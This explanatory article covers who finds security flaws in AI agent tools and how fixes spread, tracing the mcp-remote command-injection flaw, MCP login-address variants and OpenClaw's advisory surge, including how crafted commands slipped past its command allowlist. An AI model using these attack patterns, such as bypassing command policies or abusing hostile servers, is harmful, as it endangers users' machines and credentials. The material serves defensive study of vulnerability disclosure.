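# Who finds security flaws in AI agent tools, and how the fixes spread between projects

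## Agent tools, vulnerability records and the routes a fix can take

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks. The model itself only produces text. Agent tools are the software that turns this text into actions, such as opening files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages from someone's account. They include frameworks (kits of code for building agents), coding assistants that edit and run a programmer's files, connectors that link a model to an outside service, and plug-ins and skills that add an ability to an existing assistant. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers such a connection, for example to a calendar or a company's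 customer records. The assistant that connects to it is the MCP client.

Like all software, agent tools have security flaws, mistakes that let someone make a program do what its makers never meant to allow. Most of these are old kinds of mistake. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) gathered 295 security notices from the code-sharing site GitHub that mention language-model components, and found no new class of coding mistake among them. The most common were code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data. In an injection flaw, the computer runs text from outside as part of a command or program.

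Agent tools differ from other software in how much a flawed one can reach. A photo viewer may have an equally elementary bug, but it has little reason to hold passwords or run commands, and the operating system can deny it both. An agent tool needs such powers to be useful. It often runs with its user's permissions and has access to the user's files, the keys to online accounts and a command line, where typed commands can make a computer do nearly anything. *MCP Security Statistics 2026* (Kumar, 2026) reports an audit by the security company Astrix in which 88% of more than 5,200 MCP servers needed credentials, and a Clutch Security finding that 86% of MCP servers run on developers' own machines. Both companies sell protection for such systems, so the figures are best treated as rough.

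Agents also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers. As Shifat and colleagues point out, a model's output can trigger file operations, commands, database queries and calls to other services, so a stranger's text can lead to any of these actions before anyone looks at it.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

One example is mcp-remote, a small program that the developer Glen Maddern and other contributors wrote to connect assistants to remote MCP servers. Early MCP servers ran on the same machine as the assistant, and when remote ones appeared, applications such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf could not yet connect to them. The assistant treated mcp-remote as a local server, and mcp-remote passed everything on to the remote one. If the remote server required a login, mcp-remote opened the login page in the user's browser, at an address that the server supplied.

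Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote did not properly check an address sent by the server, so a hostile server could use it to run commands on the user's computer. This kind of flaw is called remote code execution (RCE). According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), an attacker could fully control those commands on Windows, and on macOS and Linux could start programs with less control over what they did. The user only had to connect to a hostile server, or to a trusted one over an unencrypted connection that someone on the same network had hijacked.

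Or Peles, a researcher at JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages, found the flaw. It was then a zero-day, meaning the software's maker did not know about it. The order of later events suggests coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maker time, commonly 90 days, to fix it before publication. JFrog thanks Maddern for a prompt fix but does not say when it reported the flaw, so the time between the report and the fix is unknown.

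Fixing a flaw and releasing the fix are separate steps. Maddern changed the source code, and the corrected program was then released as version 0.1.16 on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads*, a copy of an article on the news site The Hacker News, gives the release date as 17 June 2025.

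The flaw became public 22 days later. On 23 June, JFrog had reserved a number for it in the CVE list, the shared international list of publicly known flaws. JFrog is one of the organisations authorised to issue these numbers. It published the record on 9 July at 12:41 UTC. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment at 13:05, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw at 13:15. At 15:30 GitHub published an advisory, a public notice that names a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. GitHub numbered the advisory GHSA-6xpm-ggf7-wc3p, and its staff finished reviewing it at 18:08. GitHub's *mcp-remote exposed to OS command injection via untrusted MCP server connections* (2025) and JFrog's post give the same day and versions.

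During those 22 days, people who happened to update got the fix without knowing they needed it. Everyone else had no particular reason to update, while anyone could compare the old and corrected code to look for the flaw. After 9 July the flaw was a one-day in every old copy, meaning it was publicly known but still unfixed.

No public record covers the last stage, installation. Users start mcp-remote through a line in their assistant's settings file, which calls npx, a program that fetches an npm package and runs it. Unless that line specifies the latest version, npx can keep running a copy it stored earlier. Dependabot, the GitHub service that warns projects about flawed packages they rely on, sends alerts only for advisories that GitHub has reviewed, according to GitHub's documentation, so its warnings could not have begun before 18:08. It also works from the package lists in code repositories,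 so it does not check settings files on users' laptops.

Nobody knows how many old copies stayed in use. The 437,000 in the headline counts downloads, and one user can account for many. Kumar treats the number as 437,000 "environments" and, in the article's conclusion, says those environments leaked emails. The email leak happened in a different incident, involving a package named postmark-mcp. Snyk, which sells flaw-scanning software, put downloads at about 226,600 a week in early 2026 on its page *mcp-remote vulnerabilities*, with no breakdown by version.

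### What the fields of the record mean

The official entry is MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), MITRE being the nonprofit that runs the CVE list. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | JFrog | Who assigned the number and wrote the entry; here also the finder's employer |
| Dates | Reserved 23 June 2025, published 9 July 2025 | JFrog knew of the flaw by 23 June; neither date is that of discovery |
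| Affected versions | npm package mcp-remote, 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | Whether a given copy has the flaw; the entry treats all other versions as safe |
| Weakness class | CWE-78, OS command injection | The kind of mistake, from a shared catalogue, and so what to look for in similar programs |
| Severity | 9.6 out of 10, critical | How bad a successful attack would be, in JFrog's estimate |
| Discovery | External | Someone outside the project found the flaw; the entry has no name |
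| References | JFrog's two notices and a link to the code change | Where to find the explanation and the fix |
| CISA's assessment | Exploitation none, automatable no, technical impact total | What CISA knew 24 minutes after publication |

JFrog calculated the severity score with CVSS, a standard formula, from a few judgements: an attacker can work over the network, with little difficulty and no account on the victim's machine, but the victim has to do something first, in this case connect. The score is easy to misread because it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A different score, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Arawa's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a copy of the record on a French company's site, shows the EPSS score falling from 0.11% to 0.04% on 16 July 2025. GitHub's advisory has the same 9.6 severity score as the CVE record, but it is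 based on the same judgements, so it isn't an independent check. The US database has since marked the flaw "Deferred", so a second opinion from there is unlikely.

CISA's "none", which means that the agency knows of no attacks and no public demonstration, was also soon out of date. JFrog published a demonstration that same day, and MITRE's record still has the earlier assessment.

Copies of a record can also lose information. Arawa's page has "No solution given by the vendor" under fixes, although version 0.1.16 had been out for weeks. The CVE record links to JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), which names Peles, who found the flaw. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package, versions >=0.0.5 <0.1.16* (2025) has "Unknown" under credit.

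OSV, an open database and format, has more precise entries that tie each flaw to the versions or commits (single recorded changes to the code) that introduced and fixed it. OSV's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) identifies the exact commit that fixed the flaw. OSV's software built this entry from the CVE record, but the CVE record links to Maddern's repository, while OSV's entry links, without explanation, to one of the same name under another account. The commit's identifier is the same in both, so it is a better starting point for tracing the fix.

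None of these formats has a field for whether a language model played any part in a flaw, a point Shifat and colleagues make about GitHub's format. The missing field doesn't matter for mcp-remote, because the danger arose when the program connected, before the model had produced any output.

### The four kinds of finder

A finder is the person, group or automated system that first recognises a flaw, whether or not they report it. Makers find flaws in their own tools through testing and code review, and may fix them without publishing an advisory. Users come across flaws while doing other work, when a tool deletes the wrong folder or runs a command nobody approved, and may well report them as ordinary bugs without recognising the security problem. Outside researchers, like Peles, search deliberately, for pay, reputation or curiosity. Attackers look just as hard but keep their findings secret,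 so the public usually learns of them from the damage. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws known to have been used in attacks.

The kinds of finder overlap in practice. *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes how researchers at the security firm Veria Labs were using MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, to debug an experiment on a different program when they noticed that the Inspector had the same weakness. They were security researchers, but they found this flaw while using the tool. When an attacker finds a flaw first, the advisory will normally name whoever noticed the attack, if it names anyone.

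All four groups now use AI systems. Makers have models review their code, users ask an assistant why a tool misbehaved, and attackers have access to much the same models as everyone else. The firmest numbers concern hackers who work through bug bounty platforms, which pay for reports of flaws. Kumar cites a 2026 report by one such platform, Bugcrowd, in which 82% of hackers used AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. Kumar also cites a 2025 report by its competitor HackerOne, which counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous "hackbots". An automated finder belongs in the same category as whoever set it to work, since that person decides whether to tell the maker about the flaw.

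### The four routes for a flaw and its fix

In the summer of 2025, Veria Labs and another security firm found that many MCP clients besides mcp-remote opened whatever login address a server supplied, according to Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned*. These programs are related in different ways, which determine whether one project's fix helps another.

The closest tie between projects is a package dependency, where a program uses code that someone else maintains and publishes separately. The project that supplies the code is upstream, and the projects that use it are downstream. A fix reaches users by this route only after the upstream maintainers release it, each downstream project adopts the new version, and users install the result. Veria Labs therefore overstated the speed when it wrote that a change to Anthropic's MCP toolkit for the TypeScript programming language, which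 made the toolkit refuse dangerous kinds of address, improved security "instantly" across all the tools built on it. Automatic updates can shorten the wait, and Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the coding assistants from Anthropic and Google, both have them.

Sometimes a project has no upstream fix to wait for, because the flaw is in how its own code uses a package. Gemini CLI and mcp-remote both used a popular package named `open` to launch the browser, and that package's documentation makes callers responsible for checking untrusted input. Each project that had skipped the check had to repair its own code.

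A fork is a separate project that starts from a copy of another project's code and history. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) reports that forks make up more than 40% of the repositories on GitHub, though many are short-lived copies made to propose a change. A fork from before a fix keeps the flaw until its own maintainers notice the upstream fix and merge it. The team behind Qwen Code, a fork of Gemini CLI, did so quickly. Smaller forks get less help because vulnerability databases track only the well-known ones. Pkg Stats' *@robertohuertasm/mcp-remote* describes a fork of mcp-remote that began from version 0.1.38, which already included the fix for CVE-2025-6514. Had it begun from 0.1.15, its users would have had the flaw under a package name that appears in no advisory for that CVE.

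Copied code is harder to trace because developers paste in a function or file from another project, or from an official example, without its history. Obsidian Security blames much of the login-address problem on this copying, describing similar issues as "often stemming from insecure code in open-source references", but gives no count. The copy gets fixed only if its maintainer learns that the original was faulty, remembers or finds out where the code came from, and corrects it by hand.

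The loosest tie is between separately written projects with the same design. They share no code, but their makers faced the same task and made the same mistake. The result is a variant, the same kind of flaw with the same trigger in another module or project. Claude Code and mcp-remote were related in this way, so Maddern's fix did not repair Claude Code, whose makers had to learn of their own flaw and write their own fix. The same would be true of the *mcp-remote* listed on pkg.go.dev, a rewrite in Go that also opens a browser when a server requires a login. CVE-2025-6514 covers only the npm package, so checking whether the Go version ever had the flaw is left to its author.

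A project can move from one route to another. Cherry Studio, a desktop assistant, had a variant of the flaw and fixed it with a package that the internet company Cloudflare had written to fix one of its own client libraries. Cherry Studio now depends on that package, so it can receive any later correction from Cloudflare as an ordinary update.

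## What long-run studies of open-source flaws show

Agent tools have existed for only a few years, which is too short to show how long their flaws last or how reliably people fix them. Browsers, operating systems and package registries have much longer records, which researchers have studied since at least 2005. Those studies are the best available baseline for agent tools, because developers write them in the same languages, publish them on the same sites and build them from the same packages.

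### Many eyes

In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known claim about bugs in open-source software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The idea is that if strangers can read the code, one of them will notice the flaw.

Reading code is a weak way of finding flaws. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) follows more than a billion lines of code through the histories of three types of open-source software. The method treats each edit as an inspection, because a programmer who changes a piece of code has a chance to notice a flaw in it. The strict version of this assumption counts only changes to the flawed lines themselves, while the generous version counts a change anywhere in the same file. For several of the codebases, the estimated chance of discovery was 20% or less, even over many releases. The total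 chance is higher, because the method leaves out functional testing and the detection of attacks, but Raymond's claim is about reading.

Openness also made little difference to how long a private group could keep a flaw secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined 207 exploits, or working attack code, that one such group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It followed 127 of them from the group's discovery of the flaw until the flaw became public or the study ended. The flaws stayed secret for an estimated average of 6.5 years in open-source software and 6.9 years in closed software. With so few cases, the margins of error run from roughly 4.5 to 9.5 years for both, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of openness. The sample also leaves out flaws that outsiders caught before the group could find them.

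Flaws in open-source code can go unreported for years, and one likely reason is that users rarely read the code. OpenSSL, an encryption library, supported as much as two thirds of web traffic in 2014 on a tiny budget, and its Heartbleed flaw was in the public code for years before anyone reported it. Flaws can also go unnoticed for years in Python packages, which are closer in scale to most agent tools. Shifat and colleagues cite research by Alfadel and colleagues on 1,396 vulnerability reports affecting 698 Python packages, in which flaws often took more than three years to surface.

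### Paid searches and the supply of flaws

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report security flaws. In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner compared the cost of the bounties for Chrome and Firefox with the cost of hiring security staff. Most reports came from inside Google and Mozilla, but according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), by 2012 outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical flaws than Google's staff did.

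*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of the same two browsers, suggests that searching for flaws is most useful before release. It looks at rediscovery, which is when a second person reports the same flaw. Rediscovery is more common when a flaw is easy to find, but also when a fix is slow, because hunters have more time to find the flaw. The study therefore also considers the number of hunters and the average time to a fix. Together, these measures indicate that flaws are easier to find in development releases, the unfinished versions that testers run, and that developers probably fix most of the easy ones there. Google and Mozilla can afford this kind of searching, but a connector that one developer maintains for free usually has neither a bounty nor a crowd of testers.

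Studies disagree on whether finding and fixing flaws eventually leaves fewer to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that it does and found no clear sign of depletion in mature software. If a program has so many flaws that removing one barely lowers an attacker's chance of finding another, looking for them may not be worth the effort, especially since attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw in copies nobody has updated. A year later, Ozment and Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited its code for years. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *SoK* and consider the question open.

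The two findings are compatible if flaws run out only when a project is audited for a long time and adds new code slowly. Most mature software keeps adding features, which bring new flaws. Agent tools change even faster. For example, mcp-remote fixed a 2025 flaw in version 0.1.16 and has since reached at least version 0.1.38. Flaws in such tools are therefore unlikely to run out soon.

### Rediscovery and the case for secrecy

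Neel Mehta at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unreported for years. The chance that a second, independent party finds the same flaw is called the rediscovery rate, and it largely determines how dangerous it is to keep a known flaw secret. Coordinated disclosure relies on a low rate, because the finder and the maker keep the flaw secret for 90 days, and users could be hurt if somebody else found it in that time.

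Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the private group's flaws other people had found and published by the end of each year. The median was 5.76% a year, which most later writers give as 5.7%.

Assuming the risk is the same every day, if 5.7% of flaws get a second finder within a year, about 1.4% get one within 90 days. The other 94.3% have no second finder after a year. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so the share with no second finder after 90 days is 0.943 to the power 0.247, or 98.6%.

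Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery over 90-day periods directly and got 0.87%. That figure is probably low, because it is a median over many short periods, some with no rediscoveries. Their survival estimate, an average secret life of 6.9 years, gives a higher rate of about 13.5% a year, or 3.5% in 90 days, assuming a constant daily risk. The yearly rate they measured includes flaws whose status nobody could establish, while the survival estimate includes only those that were clearly still secret or clearly public.

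Herr and colleagues used software makers' own records to study 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct their first version, from July 2017, which included duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had filed against its own reports.

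| Estimate | Within a year | Within 90 days, if the risk were even | Within 90 days, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private exploits | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

The assumption that rediscovery risk is spread evenly over the year is badly wrong for Chrome and Android, where more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Almost all of the year's risk falls inside the disclosure window. Some of this clustering comes from how vendors keep records. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is out, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* accounts for this by estimating the chance of a second report on each day after the first, counting only flaws that are still unfixed.

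The two teams also studied different groups of finders. The RAND flaws belonged to a group that wanted usable attacks, and RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when someone else made it public. The Chrome and Android flaws came from people who all reported to the same company, often using similar testing tools. These flaws may also have been easier to find. In figures that Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, gave Herr and colleagues, 16.9% of flaws in the most severe tier had a second finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

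Intelligence agencies also have to consider the chance that someone else will find a flaw they keep secret, and they keep flaws secret for longer. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Google recorded 287 serious Android flaws in 2016. Herr and colleagues calculate that other people would have found 17 of them at a rediscovery rate of 6%, and 63 at a rate of 21.9%. An agency can argue that its silence does the public little harm if the low rate is right, but if the high rate is right, it is leaving people exposed to many flaws that somebody else already knows about. Even at 5.7% a year, someone else will find about a quarter of the flaws an agency holds for five years.

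Ablon and Bogart see arguments for both secrecy and disclosure. A low rediscovery rate may mean that another usable flaw nearly always exists, so disclosing one protects people only modestly. But the rate is above zero, and a single rediscovery can cause severe harm. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a more basic problem with RAND's data, which measure how often secret flaws become public. Critics of secrecy worry about foreign agencies that find the same flaw and also keep it secret, and nobody outside those agencies can count those cases.

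For agent tools, the higher estimates of how often people independently find the same flaw seem more accurate. Most flaws in these tools are of old and well-understood kinds, and many researchers are examining the same few products. Veria Labs and another firm, for example, found the same login-address problem in the same summer. AI systems that search for flaws should make this more common, since anyone can run the same model on the same code. Lbath and colleagues write that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, within six weeks, and that attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public.

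### From flaw to fix to installed update

Older research on fixes mostly describes a slow process. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş searched download records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited a flaw before its disclosure. They found 18 such flaws. Their main result, which Lbath and colleagues still cite, is that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. The true average may be longer, because the method misses attacks on flaws that nobody has disclosed.

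In 2017 Li and Paxson examined 4,080 security fixes from 682 open-source projects and found that about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. This is a particular problem for projects that depend on the code, because an advisory may still list the partly fixed version as safe. Alfadel and colleagues found that more than half of the flaws in the Python packages they studied had no fix when the flaws became public.

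Once a fix is released, it still has to reach the projects that use the flawed package. Shifat and colleagues point to two studies of npm, the registry that distributes mcp-remote. Decan and colleagues followed nearly 400 security reports through a network of about 610,000 packages and described how a flaw in one package spreads to those that depend on it. The version limits that developers set cause part of the delay in spreading fixes. A package that accepts only version 1.2 of a library will not pick up a fix released as version 1.3, and everything that depends on that package gets the old copy too. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a small number of maintainers' accounts could affect large parts of the registry, and that many packages still relied on vulnerable code years after the flaw became public. In principle, this concentration could help fixes spread as much as it helps attacks,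 since a few well-connected maintainers who update promptly can bring many packages with them.

Automation helps, but only partly. In studies that Lbath and colleagues collect, most projects kept outdated dependencies, but they accepted 65% of the security updates that GitHub's Dependabot proposed automatically, and only 3% of those updates broke the software. Silent updates, which install without asking, reached half of a group of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. Inside companies, a patch for desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. The slower figures are the relevant comparison for mcp-remote because it has no silent updates.

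### A decade of records up to October 2026

Nearly all of that research covers flaws found by people and simple automated testers. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues at NIST (the US standards institute), Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland set out to measure what changed once language models could find flaws unaided. They reviewed what the AI systems can do, then checked the predicted consequences against public records.

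Their main source was the CVE list as of 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records published since 2018. To measure the time from report to fix, they sampled 1,417 advisories, going back to 2016, from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software makers. They checked this against Chrome's bug tracker. Their data on attacks came from CISA's KEV catalogue and collections of published exploit code. They dated flaws by the software release that introduced them where they could.

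| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records published, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Share of records rated high or critical | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited | 3,987 (2025) | 10,326 |
| Median days from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 in every year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median days from CVE record to KEV listing | 2 to 5 in every year since 2022 | Within the same range |
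| Median days from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 (2020 to 2025) | 5 |

Disclosures rose from 4,302 records in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, with increases in every class of flaw. Most of the rise came from vendors and projects reporting flaws in their own software. Their records rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far because they already had access to the code.

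Flaws at least ten years old and rated high or critical also surfaced 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October as in 2025. Most of that increase follows from the general surge, since the share of old flaws among dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Dates exist for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2% to 3% of the rest, so the finding is much firmer for Linux than for software in general. It still bears on the depletion debate, because severe flaws remained in code that thousands of people had used for a decade, some of which experts had audited, and the records show no sign yet that the supply is ending.

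It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Only 268 of the 2025 records credit an AI system with the discovery. Between January and October 2026 the number was 2,290, but that is under 3% of the total. These counts are minimums, because most records do not name any tool. The number of records also depends on how readily organisations issue them. Six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel, account for two thirds of the increase. But Lbath and colleagues found the same upward trend in severity when they held the set of issuers fixed, so a change in who was issuing records is unlikely to explain that trend.

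The steady time to fix is the surprising result, and the one that needs the most careful interpretation. The Zero Day Initiative medians cover only flaws that makers fixed, so they would not change if a maker kept fixing the same number of flaws at the same speed while unanswered reports piled up. The sample also excludes flaws credited to AI systems. Its latest quarter has the highest median on record, 148 days against the programme's 120-day deadline, but with only 28 cases that could be chance. The Chrome figures are more reassuring, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026, down from 50 between 2020 and 2023.

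Whether a reported flaw gets fixed seems to depend on how the report reaches the maker, and this was so before AI. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported 376 between 2019 and 2021, and 93% were fixed. OSS-Fuzz, an automatic testing service built into the projects it tests, got 71% of its reports fixed within 90 days. For syzbot, which sends automatic reports to Linux kernel developers in bulk, the figure was 26%. The AI-run programmes that now send bulk reports do no better. These programmes differ in what they test and how serious their findings are, so the delivery method may explain only part of the gap.

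The attack figures leave out the peak of the surge because Lbath and colleagues needed several months of follow-up for each flaw. Their attack data stop at records published in mid-July, before the largest monthly counts. The KEV median also covers only flaws that reached the catalogue within 90 days, so it measures how quickly CISA learned of those attacks, not how many flaws attackers used. Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, uses a different measure and reports a large fall in the time to attack, but most of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues say their own result could mean that defenders have absorbed the extra flaws without slowing down, or that attackers are not yet using AI on a scale that shows up in the catalogues. They say the records are not enough to distinguish between the two.

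As with mcp-remote, none of these records track what happens to a fix after its release. The closest available figure comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which reported that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, even though attackers were already using them.

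## Who gets credit in advisories for agent tools

The public record of security flaws in agent tools covers only a short period but is already sizeable. Most of it is in GitHub's advisories. Many of these name the person who reported the flaw, which makes them the most direct evidence of who finds flaws in agent tools. But the number of advisories depends partly on how many people are looking for flaws and how a project handles their reports.

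### Old mistakes in new software

Shifat and colleagues searched the advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". The search returned 295 advisories covering 133 packages. A keyword search also catches software that merely mentions a language model, so they read each package's documentation and sorted the packages by hand. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 of the advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16 were general tools that often support such systems, including databases that store text for a model to look up. The other 33 had little to do with language models.

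The advisories carried 99 different labels from CWE, a catalogue of coding mistakes. Code injection was the most common, appearing 24 times. One of the two labels for command injection and the label for unsafe loading of stored data each appeared 22 times. Path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside a program's intended folder, appeared 18 times. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that two standard code scanners together missed about two thirds of a later set of advisories for one agent, although the usual methods should in principle catch such familiar mistakes.

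One of the 295 advisories concerns spacy-llm, an add-on that connects a text-processing library to language models. Its label, code injection, is correct but does not cover the template for writing prompts through which the dangerous text arrived. Advisories have no field for a model's part in a flaw, and that matters more here than it did for mcp-remote.

To recover such details, two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories and classified them using a second list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. They put 20 advisories under "excessive agency", meaning that the model had more freedom or power than was safe, and 18 under prompt injection, in which someone's text manipulates the model. The largest category, with 44, was "supply chain", meaning risks from components, models or data that come from elsewhere. It included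 37 kinds of coding mistake, so we can infer little about causes from its size.

Pairing the two lists is more informative because it shows that command injection was the most common coding mistake under excessive agency. In these cases, a model could trigger an old kind of mistake. Counting such cases requires reading each advisory.

Shifat and colleagues did not count finders. They also stopped collecting data in January 2026, just as the agent tool with the most advisories was publishing its first.

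### OpenClaw's first 600 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer. It takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, edit files and control a browser. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, over the next four days.

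*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 April. OpenClaw published 73 by 16 February and another 150 by the end of that month, while it was still merging fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 followed in March and early April.

Others have counted the advisories at different times and in different ways. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) used OpenClaw's own advisory page. Zhang and colleagues downloaded every published advisory from GitHub. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted only the advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed. Steinberger gave the project's own figure on OpenClaw's blog.

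| Date in 2026 | Advisories so far | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 73 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 28 February | 223 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 10 March | 255 | Gooding |
| 15 April | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | OpenClaw |
| 15 May | 602 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 23 September | 629 | Segal and colleagues, reviewed advisories only |

The pace fell from about twelve a day in late February to between four and five a day from mid-April to mid-May. Steinberger attributes the drop in incoming reports to the project's security work. Researchers may also have found the easiest flaws first, or moved on to other projects. The September figure leaves out advisories that GitHub had not reviewed, so it does not show that advisories nearly stopped.

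Some tallies differ widely from these. Li and colleagues found public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories in April, when the project had published more than 400. Trackers follow different rules, and the project's two name changes also affected how databases indexed the flaws.

Few of the flaws were in the parts of OpenClaw that deal directly with the model. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned 121 advisories to the gateway, the central program that passes messages between the other parts, and 119 to the connections to messaging services. Another 77 concerned the command policy, which controls what OpenClaw may run, and 11 concerned the material that the model reads, such as its instructions and the conversation so far.

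### Why fixes to the command policy did not end the series

OpenClaw's command policy includes a list of approved commands that the assistant may run without asking the user again. To apply the list, the software has to identify which program a line of text will start, and OpenClaw did this by analyzing the text.

The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, rewrites each line by its own rules before running it. The program it starts then applies further rules to its own options. Whenever OpenClaw read a line differently from the shell, the line could pass the policy as harmless and still do something the user had never approved.

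Suwansathit and colleagues studied three flaws of this kind, which OpenClaw's developers fixed as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February. In the first, the shell joined pieces of text that OpenClaw had read separately. The developers fixed this by refusing any command with the construction that caused it. The second involved programs that bundle many tools into one, so approving the bundle for one purpose could approve it for others. This fix needed a new module, because the existing code could not represent a program that contains other programs. In the third, a program accepted shortened names for an option that the policy blocked only under its full name, so the developers made OpenClaw work out each option's full name before checking it.

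Each of the three fixes closed one gap between how OpenClaw and the shell interpret a command, but did nothing about the other two. Shells have many rules for interpreting commands, and different operating systems have different shells. Two flaws that the security company AISLE reported earlier in February seem to have had the same cause, and one of them was specific to Windows. A researcher who understood that cause could therefore keep looking for new flaws after every fix.

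To end the series, a policy would have to either interpret each line exactly as the shell will or refuse every line it can't fully interpret. A policy that refuses such lines is much easier to build, but it means blocking some harmless commands or asking the user about them. OpenClaw's maintainers have already had complaints when they tightened other restrictions. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the cluster of 77 advisories to this one assumption but trace only a few of them in detail, so the exact share it caused is unknown.

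Something similar happened in the connections to messaging services. Of 35 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined there, 13 arose because OpenClaw recognised approved senders by a display name or username, which people can change, instead of the permanent account number. On Telegram, the project's own tests treated matching by username as a feature, so they could not have exposed the mistake. Each connection had its own code for checking senders. If they had shared this code, the same mistake might have produced a single advisory, so a project's total number of advisories depends partly on how its code is organised.

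### Names in the credit lines

Only one published count of the credits in an agent tool's advisories seems to exist. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, AISLE co-founder Stanislav Fort checked the credits on the first 73 OpenClaw advisories. The post is partly an advertisement for AISLE, whose AI system searches code for flaws, but the credits are public, so anyone can check the count.

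The 73 advisories contain 75 credits because some have more than one finder. AISLE had 15 credits, the account vincentkoc had 9, p80n-sec had 6, yueyueL and akhmittra had 5 each, and aether-ai-agent had 4. Everyone else shared the remaining 31. The credits suggest many people working separately, with no one responsible for much more than a fifth of the findings, although Suwansathit and colleagues call the advisories a coordinated audit.

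Credit lines also reveal little about who or what found a flaw. AISLE's 15 credits belong to three people's GitHub accounts, and without Fort's post a reader would have no reason to suspect that an AI system had done the searching. The name aether-ai-agent may belong to another AI system, but anyone can choose such a name.

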